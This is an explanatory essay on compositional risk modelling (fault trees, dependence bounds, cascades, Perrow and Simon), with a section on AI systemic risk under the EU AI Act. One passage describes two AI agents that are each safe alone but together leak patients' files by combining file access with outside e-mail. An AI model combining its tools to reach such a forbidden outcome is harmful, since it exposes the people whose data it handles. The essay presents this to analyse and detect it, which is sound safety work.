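# Compositional modelling in systemic risk assessment, and its use for AI risk

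## Risk, systemic risk and compositional models

Analysts use compositional modelling to estimate the risk to a connected system. They model the parts separately, specify how the parts depend on one another, and combine the two to compute results for the whole. Nuclear engineers have worked roughly like this since the 1970s, researchers studying banking crises since 2008, and a small group of AI researchers since about 2025. The older and still more common approach is to assess each hazard on its own. This takes less work and is adequate for many purposes, but it may not be adequate for a system in which one part's failure can cause others to fail. Explaining why requires a fairly precise definition of risk.

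### Risk, hazard and harm

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, boiled a risk analysis down to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p*, and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" because they thought the common description, probability times consequence, was misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a single death both equal 0.01 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. Keeping the list of scenarios, with the probability and consequence of each, preserves this difference. Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities,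 starting from the worst, produces a curve showing the chance of at least any given level of damage. Paté-Cornell, in a primer on quantitative risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, still characterises risk by the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios, and cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 paper for it.

Probability here means a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick kept the word "frequency" for what is counted in repeated trials, and used frequencies only to fix the probability scale. Giving something a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. They needed this definition because the accidents that matter most have rarely or never happened, so there is little or nothing to count. When critics objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete, Kaplan and Garrick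 proposed adding an entry for "everything else" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. This doesn't supply the missing scenarios, but it does force the analyst to estimate their combined probability.

A hazard is a source of danger, and it can exist for years without hurting anybody. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in a liner. Harm is the loss itself, a separate and later event that safeguards such as the liner's hull can prevent.

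Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, argue that the 1981 scheme assumes a system with clear boundaries, traceable consequences and quantifiable uncertainties. They keep its three questions and add four: over what timeframe, how our own actions might change the system, what assumptions the model makes, and for whom the outcome matters.

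### Dependence, feedback and emergence

A hospital may depend on three different companies for power, water and telecoms. The companies also depend on each other, since the waterworks pumps with grid electricity, the phone masts need the grid once their batteries run down, and the power company's repair crews coordinate by phone. Analysts use the term interdependence when dependence runs in both directions, as it does between power and phones.

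A disturbance that travels along such links, from the grid to the pumps to the wards, is a cascade. Feedback occurs when the effects return to where they started: the outage silences the phones, the crews work more slowly, and the outage lasts longer. (Feedback can also calm a system down, as a thermostat does. Risk analysts mostly worry about the other kind.)

An emergent property comes from the interaction of a system's parts and belongs to no part alone. Logan and colleagues give the example of flood defences. A model of a stronger levee may show less flooding, but people then build houses behind the levee, and in the long run more property is exposed to flooding. This added exposure comes from the levee and the housing market together. Emergent effects like this may still be calculable. An analyst who includes the link between levees and house-building can compute the effect, at least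 roughly, but will miss it without that link, however good the flood model is.

### Three meanings of systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces its use through the economics of the 1980s and 1990s, where it described shocks that spread from one institution to others, and into policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. The Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) quotes George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who define it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts, and say the visible sign is that most of the parts move together. The article favors this definition over ones that confuse the breakdown with its cause, but acknowledges that "breakdown" is itself hard to define.

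Regulators needed a definition they could apply, so the IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defined systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy. A fall in share prices would qualify if it weakened banks so much that they stopped lending, but not if it only made people poorer. Under the guidance, a bank's importance depends on its size, whether others could take over its services, and how closely it is connected to the rest of the system. Several small banks can together matter a good deal if they all get into trouble at once.

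Outside finance, "systemic risk" can apply to any connected system. *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* (Gambhir, Albert and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the potential for individual failures to cascade into system-wide breakdown, within one system or across several. One of its cases is the food and energy crisis of 2008. Oil prices surged, which made fertiliser and farm fuel more expensive and diverted crops to biofuel, while drought, speculation and export restrictions pushed food prices up further. Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributed, but Gambhir and colleagues consider the overall link between the oil and food price surges well established.

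Logan and colleagues have a similar conception and show what a method needs to capture. If a tsunami damages several coastal bridges, a simple method can estimate the cost of replacing them. But ambulances can also no longer reach the undamaged hospitals inland, and counting that loss requires following a chain from bridges to roads to patients. If one bridge also carried a power line to the depots that supply the repair work, the damage to the bridge would delay its own repair, and a method that only follows chains forward cannot represent this. They say that assessments in practice rarely go beyond the direct damage or the simpler chains.

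The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. Under *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which are models that can do a wide range of tasks. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale down the value chain, into the products that other firms build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* of the same edition, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

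*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns against confusing this with the Act's other category, "high-risk" AI systems. That category depends mainly on what people use a system for, such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure, while systemic risk applies to the general-purpose model itself. The code of practice that accompanies the Act, from July 2025, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, also mentions cascades, ending a long list of dangers with a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or a whole field of activity. The cascade is only one item on that list, though it is almost the whole idea in the other two meanings of systemic risk.

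Hacker and colleagues call the legal definition a conceptual error, because research on systemic risk in fields such as finance focuses on interactions between components rather than the properties of any one of them. On their reading of the Act, a risk counts as systemic only if the most advanced models make it markedly greater than older models do. A risk that old and new models pose about equally doesn't count, however severe it is. Suppose many banks run older models trained on similar data, and all of them sell the same assets at once. An economist would call that systemic, but it probably isn't under the Act. Hacker and colleagues accept that legislators may have sound reasons to put heavy duties on only a few models, such as sparing small firms or having a clear cutoff. They ask that the law present this as a choice about whom to regulate, which seems right. The legal definition determines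 who has obligations, including an obligation to model the risks, but it is little help in deciding what the model should contain. The cascading meaning is the useful one for that purpose, because it defines systemic risk as risk whose likelihood or severity depends on how disturbances spread and grow through connected systems.

### A short history

The methods developed in separate fields. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400, was the breakthrough for probabilistic risk assessment, the practice of listing accident scenarios and estimating the probability and consequence of each. It is best known for curves comparing the yearly frequency of deaths from air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters. In the 1980s, accident researchers began to doubt that finding the broken part could explain a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*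 (1984) that in complicated, tightly coupled plants, small faults will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 then prompted many models of contagion through networks of banks. Gambhir and colleagues remark that outside finance, the assessment of systemic risk is much newer than ordinary risk analysis. Since 2025, researchers have begun to apply some of these methods to advanced AI.

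### One hospital, assessed three ways

Back to the hospital, with invented numbers. Let the damage be the number of operations that it has to cancel in a year.

| Service | Chance of a long failure in a year, from the supplier's own faults | Operations cancelled if only this service fails | Expected cancellations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Water | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Telecoms | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 |

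Each row is an isolated assessment, meaning an estimate for one component that leaves out its links to the others. There may be nothing wrong with any of these estimates, but Kaplan and Garrick held that risk is relative to what the observer knows. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who would have called his mailbox perfectly safe, not knowing that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, the water company's engineer may know the pipes and pumps perfectly but have no idea what else stops at the hospital when the grid goes down.

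Adding the last column gives 2.7 cancelled operations a year. This simple sum of isolated assessments contains only the information in the rows, although it looks like a statement about the hospital as a whole. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the scenarios on a list to be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears twice. Three companies working separately can't guarantee that. A storm that stops both power and water may appear on two lists as two unrelated events.

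For a compositional model the analyst has to ask about the links. Suppose the answers are these. A long power failure stops the water pumps half the time. A hospital with neither power nor water cannot limp along with a reduced programme: it has to close and move its patients, and it loses 1,000 operations. A year's expected cancellations from power failures are then

0.02 × (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100) = 11

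and with the 0.5 and 0.2 from water and telecoms failing on their own, the total comes to about 11.7. That is more than four times the simple sum, and the analyst got there without changing a single figure in the table.

Whether the simple sum is too high or too low depends on the links. If a phone failure cancelled only operations that a power failure would have cancelled anyway, the simple sum would count those operations twice whenever both failures happened together, and would be too high. The figure of 11.7 is also incomplete, because it leaves out the loop in which dead phones slow the repair of the grid. A model that included this loop would have to follow the outage hour by hour. A compositional model shows which links the analyst has included, but it can still leave out an important one.

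### Two senses of "compositional"

In the broad sense, a model is compositional if it has separate models of the components, states the interfaces and dependencies between them, and uses both to compute results for the system. The hospital calculation is compositional in this sense, and so is a huge simulation of a national grid that its owners must run in full for each answer.

Strict compositionality is a property of a result. A result has it when the result for the whole follows from the results for the parts and the way they are connected. Write *r*(A) for the result about part A, and let *c* stand for the way A is joined to B. Then the property holds if there is some fixed rule *F* such that

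r(A joined to B by c) = F(r(A), r(B), c)

The result for the combined system can be worked out from the two results and the connection, without any other information about A and B. Mass is an example, since the mass of a machine is the sum of the masses of its parts.

Yearly probabilities of failure are not enough to calculate the 11.7 in the example, even with a diagram showing that the pumps depend on the grid. Power fails in 2% of years and water in about 2%, with half of the water failures caused by the company's own faults and half by power cuts. The same yearly figures would fit a waterworks with excellent backup generators and rotten pipes, whose failures hardly ever coincide with a power cut. An analyst can calculate the 11.7 if the water company instead reports its probability of failure as one in a hundred while the grid is up and one in two during a long outage.

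Whether strict compositionality holds therefore depends on what the analyst asks to know about each part. More detailed reports make it easier to achieve, but in the limit each report is a complete model of the part and saves no work. When a modest report is enough, the saving is considerable. If the water company replaces its pumps, it can issue a new report, and the hospital can update its own figure without studying the waterworks again. Compositionality in the broad sense does not guarantee this saving. Even when a model is carefully assembled from well-tested parts and includes every link, running the entire model may be the only way to tell whether the whole is safe, given that each part is.

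## Why separate assessments cannot determine system risk

The hospital's expected cancellations rose from 2.7 to 11.7 a year once the analyst knew how its services depended on each other. The example used invented numbers, but the problem is general.

1. The harm to a connected system depends on which failures happen together or lead to one another.
2. A separate assessment gives the probability of one failure, without its links to the others.
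3. The same separate probabilities fit very different chances of the failures happening together.

If all three premises hold, separate assessments cannot determine the risk to the system, however accurate they are. The third premise is mathematical, so it is the easiest to settle.

### What three probabilities leave open

Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards against an explosion, and each is out of order on one day in ten. The plant is unprotected only when all three are out at once. If they are always out on the same days, the plant is unprotected on one day in ten. If they are never all out on the same day, it is never unprotected. If they are independent, meaning that knowing the state of some tells you nothing about the others, the probability that it is unprotected on a given day is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one day in 1,000. In all three cases, each safeguard is out on exactly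 one day in ten.

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, give the general rule, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935. For *n* events with probabilities a₁, a₂, …, aₙ,

max(0, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The upper limit holds because the events cannot all happen together more often than the rarest of them happens. For two events, the chance of at least one happening is a₁ + a₂ − P(both). This cannot exceed 1, so P(both) is at least a₁ + a₂ − 1. The rule for more events follows by adding one event at a time. Fréchet also showed that, without information about dependence, any narrower range will be wrong in some cases. For three events with probability 0.1 each, the sum is 0.3. It would have to exceed 2 for the lower limit to be above zero,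 so the lower limit is zero.

More safeguards widen the gap. With ten, the plant would be unprotected one day in ten billion if the safeguards were independent, but the upper limit is still one day in ten. Checking the safeguards in pairs doesn't close the gap. Even if every pair among three safeguards is independent, the chance that all three are out can be anything from 0 to 0.01.

An analyst without information about the links has no basis for assuming independence. Ferson and colleagues list the idea that dependence can be ignored among the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis, though they admit that even analysts who know better sometimes ignore it for lack of data. The cautious alternative is to assume the upper limit, but then the estimated risk is no lower with three safeguards than with one. Even vague information about the links can narrow the range. If two of the safeguards share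 a repair crew, and the analyst is confident that this can only make them fail together more often than independent ones would, the range for the probability that both fail shrinks from 0–0.1 to 0.01–0.1.

The first premise is not true of every system. If any one of three events, each with probability 0.1, is enough to cause the harm, then by a companion rule of Fréchet's the probability of harm is between 0.1 and 0.3, and many decisions would be the same anywhere in that range. And if each failure causes a fixed loss regardless of what else fails, the total expected loss is the sum of the separate expected losses, whether or not the failures coincide. An insurer covering a thousand scattered houses against burglary can rely largely on separate estimates.

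The chance of a very bad year depends on whether losses coincide, even when the losses simply add up. Bernard and Vanduffel (2015) describe this problem in finance in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*. Risk managers often know how each holding in a portfolio behaves but not how the holdings move together, and limits on the portfolio's risk calculated only from the behaviour of each holding are wide. Coincidence matters most where it makes the damage disproportionately worse, as with safeguards that back each other up, or a hospital that can cope without power or without water but not without both.

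The second premise is close to true by definition. A water engineer who reports how often the pumps stop during a power cut has begun to describe a link, so the assessment is no longer isolated. Some good engineers surely do this all the time, but Gambhir and colleagues describe risk analysis as well established for single issues, single threats and particular organisations. Under that arrangement, nobody is clearly responsible for what happens between organisations.

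### What isolated assessments leave out

Isolated assessments omit four things: shared causes, cascades, feedback, and hazards that arise from interaction although nothing has failed.

A fire, a flood or a bad batch from one manufacturer can disable several components at once. If a single cause can disable every safeguard, the risk of losing them all may be about as high as the risk of that cause. Ferson and colleagues cite a 1981 fault-tree handbook, which observed that such failures often outweigh random hardware faults, and engineers have since developed ways to estimate their share. Dependence can also make joint failure less likely. If one of two safety systems always starts first, it takes most of the wear, so the two may fail together less often than independent systems would.

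Dobson's *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures* characterises a cascade as a process in which each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how, during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, trouble in natural gas production spread to the gas-fired power stations, then to the wider grid, the water system and the petrochemical industry. No single operator was responsible for the chain. Fréchet's limits hold only if each probability covers failures from every cause, including cascades from other systems. The hospital's water company counted only its own faults, which it expected in one year in a hundred. If the pumps stopped in every power failure, power and water would fail together in at least two years in a hundred, twice the apparent upper limit.

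Feedback is harder to fit into a table of yearly probabilities. When dead phones slow the repair of the grid, the power cut lasts longer and the patients are worse off, but its yearly probability stays the same.

Finally, separate assessments miss failures that occur when every component works as specified. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the power company asks its large customers, including a hospital, to switch to their own generators, as their contracts allow. The water company lowers the pressure for an hour, as its contracts allow. The hospital's water-cooled generators then shut down to prevent damage, as designed, and the wards lose power even though every component has met its specification. Software engineers have long studied cases like this under the name "feature interaction". *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which components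 pass their own checks but produce unsafe behaviour in combination.

Better failure statistics would not have helped here. If no component ever fails, every failure probability is zero, and so is the upper limit on the probability of any combination of failures, but the accident still happens. The analyst has to look for events other than failures, using methods such as STPA that examine commands and feedback.

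### Three tiers of method

Logan and colleagues sort assessment methods into three tiers, according to which consequences they can represent.

| Tier | Can represent | Leaves out | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct damage from an event, even to many assets with different owners | Effects passed on through other systems | Damage estimates based on exposure or replacement cost |
| 2 | Chains and branches of consequences that the analyst can trace back to the event | Feedback, compounding effects and emergent behaviour | Network models of disrupted services; estimates of deaths from delayed rescue |
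| 3 | Feedback, adaptation and changes in the structure of the system | No type of effect in principle, but small changes in the inputs can produce very different results | System dynamics models; agent-based models, which simulate many individual decision-makers |

The gap between the first two tiers can be large even when little is damaged. In one of their examples, heavy rain damages a single bridge in a rural region. The bridge carried the main road, so the damage cuts off several communities, delays emergency services and forces supplies to take long detours. A Tier 1 method would find little more than the cost of repairing the bridge, because no homes flood and the utilities keep working.

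A method's tier depends on what it models, not on its name. A network model belongs to Tier 1 if it traces only direct damage, to Tier 2 if it follows cascades, and to Tier 3 if it includes loops and adaptation. Logan and colleagues also stress that they rank methods, not risks. Assessing the same tsunami can require a method from any of the three tiers, depending on whether the aim is to estimate the cost of damage to bridges, the effect on patients, or how long repairs will take.

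The tiers match the four omissions only roughly. Cascades need at least Tier 2, and feedback needs Tier 3. A shared cause can fit within Tier 1 if the analyst starts from the tsunami and counts everything it hits, but three companies that each start from their own records will miss it. Hazards without failure fit least well. They would belong in Tier 3 with other emergent behaviour, but most of the examples start with a disruption, and an analyst who starts from one will miss cases like the hot afternoon.

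### Perrow's account of accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, Charles Perrow proposed an explanation for why some systems produce such surprises and others rarely do. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises it in terms of two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unfamiliar ways that operators may not see or may not immediately understand. Tight coupling means that each part is closely linked to many others, so a change in one quickly affects the rest.

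Each property is more manageable alone. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled, but anybody can see what will happen. A large university is full of unexpected interactions, but most of them take weeks to do any damage and somebody usually notices. In what Perrow called a "system accident", which requires both properties, several small faults combine in a way nobody expected, and the effects spread before the operators understand what is happening. He concluded that such accidents are bound to happen in systems with both properties, and that people should not build the ones whose accidents would be catastrophic.

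Dulac and colleagues accept the two properties but consider the conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow wrongly treats redundancy, the addition of backup devices, as the only engineering remedy. They agree that redundancy can backfire. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design, or loosen its couplings. They also don't need to foresee every accident, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone having listed all the ways it might sink.

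Dulac and colleagues' best example is air traffic control. Other researchers had cited it as evidence against Perrow, describing it as a complex, tightly coupled system with an excellent safety record. Dulac and colleagues reply that its designers deliberately decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors and the flight into phases, restricting handovers between controllers, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

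Tight coupling makes the links strong and fast, which complicates modelling, but an analyst can still represent them. Interactive complexity causes a different problem, because nobody has a full list of the links. The air traffic example also suggests that the same design decisions can make a system safer and easier to model one part at a time, since a controller who receives an aircraft at a fixed handover point doesn't need to know much about how the previous sector works.

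### Why build the model from parts

The argument so far shows that the analyst needs information about the links, but it doesn't show that the model should consist of separate parts. The analyst could instead treat the hospital as a single object and fit a statistical model to its record of cancelled operations.

A system's own record contains the effects of every link between its parts, including links that nobody has thought of. For frequent events in a stable system, estimating risk from that record may well be the better method. But the harms that worry risk analysts most have usually never happened to the system in question, so its record doesn't include them. The record also loses much of its value when the system changes, as when somebody rebuilds a waterworks. The parts often have a longer history than the whole, because the same type of pump is running in hundreds of other places.

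An undivided model can also make a system look simpler than it is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies system-safety thinking to AI, argues that treating a large general-purpose AI model as a single component may seem to reduce the number of interactions, but only groups together many components, inputs and human decisions.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explains when dividing a system is likely to work. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, temperatures have evened out within each room but still differ between rooms. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

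Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference. The rate is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that don't touch. In a square table of these rates, with each room's cubicles listed together, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Simon calls a system with this structure nearly decomposable. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once temperatures have evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the temperature of the building.

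Someone modelling a hospital hopes to avoid modelling every part of the waterworks that supplies it. The waterworks may contain thousands of valves, but if it affects the hospital only through the pressure at the mains, a short description of that pressure can replace a model of the valves.

Simon holds that such systems are far from rare in the world, though "vanishingly few" among all the systems one could think of. For example, people in an office mostly deal with their own department, and the price of most goods depends on a few other prices and some broad averages. He allows one exception in the economy for consumers, who have strong links to nearly every industry. A modeller has to treat consumers separately, and should probably do the same with electricity in a model of a city.

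Simon expects this structure because he thinks evolution favours systems made of stable subsystems. He explains why with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts and has to put down his work whenever a customer phones. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins these into larger groups of ten, so he loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora, though Simon warns against taking this figure seriously.

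The parable seems to carry over to models, where the interruption is a new fact, such as a recall of one type of pump. In a model with separate parts, only the water model has to change, whereas in an undivided model the same fact may affect every estimate. Separate parts also let people work on what they know. The water engineer can write the water model and dispute its figures without understanding surgery. A second hospital in the same town can reuse the water model, as long as it relies on the waterworks in the same way. But these practical advantages would matter little if dividing the system removed what makes it dangerous.

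### The objection from emergence

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of the critics of Perrow quoted above, thinks that the usual way of dividing does that. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). One can put a number on how reliable a water-cooled generator is, but asking how safe it is makes no sense without knowing what it is connected to. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that new technology is changing how accidents happen, and she bases her alternative model on systems theory instead of chains of broken parts.

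Researchers on complex systems go further and doubt that the parts can be separated at all. The philosopher Paul Cilliers called near-decomposability "a little optimistic" in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He says that real systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, and that because these connections are nonlinear, it is hard to say in general what effects they will have. He still wanted to keep the idea of structure, and suggested that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises a related worry from chaos theory. If small differences in starting conditions can lead to large differences in outcome, it is doubtful that anyone can disentangle one subsystem's influence from another's.

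Simon provides some evidence for this objection. He notes that when people describe a system as an outline of parts within parts, they tend to lose details about how a small piece of one part relates to a small piece of another, because the outline has no place for them. On the hot afternoon, the fatal detail was the connection between a cooling pipe in the hospital and an hour of low pressure at the waterworks. A report that water is available 99.9% of the time would have left out this connection because it gives only an average.

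The objection shows that adding up component reliabilities cannot establish that a system is safe, but it does not rule out a model that represents the interactions between components. Simon defines a complex system as one whose whole is more than the sum of its parts, but only in the sense that the whole is hard to work out from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. This can still be possible. For example, an analyst who records that the generators need a certain water pressure, and that the water company lowers the pressure in a heatwave, can work out that a heatwave could cause the blackout.

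Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two AI agents, programs that use tools to carry out tasks, can together reach a forbidden outcome even if neither can reach it alone. For example, if one agent can read patients' files and another can send e-mail outside the hospital, neither can leak a file alone, but the pair can. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves much the same result. So knowing that each agent is safe alone does not determine whether the pair is safe.

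But Spera also gives a procedure that does determine system risk. The analyst lists what each agent can do, along with rules such as "reading files and sending e-mail together allow a leak". The analyst then pools the two lists, applies the rules until they produce nothing new, and checks whether a forbidden outcome has appeared. In the terms of the first section, strict compositionality holds when the result for each part is a list of capabilities rather than a yes or a no, which somewhat undermines the paper's title. The work is a preprint by a single author with a company affiliation and a provisional patent on the method, and Spera acknowledges that the basic phenomenon has long been known in computer security. However, the example is simple enough to check by hand.

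Leveson's alternative also divides the system into controllers and the processes they control, and examines the commands and feedback that pass between them. She disagrees with the reliability engineers mainly over what to record about the parts and their connections. Although she opposes their kind of compositional model, her own model is also compositional in the broad sense of the term.

### Where the reply runs out

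Spera's procedure cannot find the leak unless someone has written down the rule that makes it possible. This is another instance of Perrow's interactive complexity, and composing models does not solve it. Known links may also be poorly understood. Dulac and colleagues report that engineers had known for two decades that foam came off the space shuttle's external tank during launch, but still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components in the most critical categories, and NASA was flying with over 3,000 waivers, which allowed flight despite unresolved potential problems. A modeller could have represented every component and still had to guess at many of the links between them.

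Even a correct list of links can go out of date. Logan and colleagues point out that a pandemic, a war or a disruptive technology can make an earlier assessment obsolete without showing that it was wrong, because the system has changed. Smaller changes, such as the water company renegotiating a contract or the hospital buying a different make of generator, can also remove an interface that two models shared. Updating one part at a time works only while the connections between parts stay the same.

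Strong coupling everywhere is a different limit, since an analyst may know every link and still gain nothing from dividing the system. If ε is as large as the numbers inside the blocks, the system has no separate blocks, and a short report on any part will be inadequate. Simon suspected that complex systems without a hierarchy might largely escape human understanding, because the calculations would exceed our memory and computing power. Computers have improved greatly since 1962, which helps with the calculations but not with finding out how strong the links are.

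A system can also move from one condition to the other, because links that are weak on ordinary days may become strong in a crisis, when stocks run low and everybody draws on the same backup. A hospital that measured its dependence on diesel deliveries in a normal year would find almost none, because its generators rarely ran. In a two-week blackout, it would compete for a few tankers with the waterworks, the phone company and every other hospital in the region.

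## Building system failures from component failures

Engineers have modelled the links between failures for about sixty years. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014), a survey of more than 150 papers, traces fault tree analysis to Bell Labs, which used it in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the component failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initial disturbance to its possible outcomes. Probabilistic risk assessments usually combine the two.

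### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

To draw a fault tree, an analyst picks an unwanted event, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst then asks the same about each cause, stopping at basic events, which need no further explanation, such as a pump failing to start. Gates show how the causes combine. An event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, and an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), a plant loses all its on-site direct current only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail, so these failures sit under an AND gate.

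Ruijters and Stoelinga's main example is a computer with one bus (the wiring between its parts), one power supply, two processors and three memory units. It can keep running without one of the processors or one of the memory units. A cut set is any set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if it would no longer be enough without one of its members. The computer has six minimal cut sets:

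- the bus;
- the power supply;
- both processors;
- any two of the three memory units, which makes three sets.

Losing all three memory units would also stop the computer, but that set isn't minimal, because losing two is enough.

If the basic events are independent and no event appears in more than one branch, the probabilities follow directly from the gates:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

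The computer does not meet the second condition, because both processors need the same power supply and the same memory. Suppose every component is out of order with probability 0.1. Each processor, together with the things it needs, is then unavailable with probability 0.21. An analyst who multiplies the two figures as if the failures were independent, and then accounts for the bus, will conclude that the computer is down 14% of the time, when the correct figure is 22%. Adding up the probabilities of the six minimal cut sets gives 24%, which is a little too high because the sum counts overlaps more than once, but it accounts for the shared power supply correctly. When failures are rare, the overlaps hardly matter, and analysts often just use the sum.

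### Event trees, and how the two join

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) contrasts fault trees, which work backwards, with methods that work forwards from an initiating event. An event tree works forwards. Each safeguard adds one branch for success and one for failure, and each path through the tree is a scenario. A scenario's yearly frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probabilities along the path.

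Suppose the hospital has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 demands. It also has batteries that keep the ventilators running while staff move patients elsewhere, and the batteries last long enough nine times out of ten. The initiating event is a long power cut, with a frequency of 0.02 a year. For now, we ignore the generators' need for cooling water.

| At least one generator starts? | Batteries last long enough? | Outcome | Frequency per year |
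|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.9999) | Not needed | Reduced programme of operations | About 0.02 |
| No (0.0001) | Yes (0.9) | Orderly evacuation | 0.0000018 |
| No (0.0001) | No (0.1) | Ventilators stop | 0.0000002 |

Each row of an event tree is a scenario with a frequency and a consequence, so the tree is a methodical way to write the kind of list Kaplan and Garrick wanted.

Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of an event tree. The event tree branches on whether a generator starts, and the failure probability of 0.0001 comes from a fault tree whose top event is "neither generator supplies power". A whole path is in effect an AND gate, with the initiating event and every failed safeguard as its inputs. When two safeguards share a component, such as a control panel that runs both the generators and the batteries, the analyst cannot simply multiply their failure probabilities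 along the path, but has to join the fault trees and find the minimal cut sets of the whole scenario.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

The 1 in 10,000 figure for the generators is 0.01 × 0.01, which is correct only if they fail independently. That is a strong assumption for two machines that probably came from the same factory, burn fuel from the same tank and stand in the same basement.

The beta-factor model corrects for this with one extra number. Let *q* be the probability that a generator fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that disables both. Then

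P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here βq is the probability of a shared failure, and the squared term is the probability that both generators fail for their own separate reasons. If 10% of failures are shared, then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

This is roughly eleven times the figure for independent generators, although each generator still fails once in 100 demands. The frequency in the last row of the event tree also rises about elevenfold.

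Almost all of the 0.0011 comes from the shared term, so adding generators barely reduces the risk. If failures were independent, a third generator would cut the risk by a factor of 100. With β at 10%, and assuming the shared cause disables all three, it cuts the risk only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Moving one generator to another building might reduce it more, if that lowers β.

Setting β to 0 makes the generators' failures independent, and setting it to 1 gives Fréchet's upper limit from the previous section, where the generators always fail together. A value in between is an estimate of where the true probability of joint failure lies between those two cases. Engineers usually base β on failure records for similar equipment, or on a checklist of how well designers have separated the components. The model cannot represent safeguards that fail together less often than independent ones would.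 It is also crude for three or more components, because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them, when a real one may disable only some.

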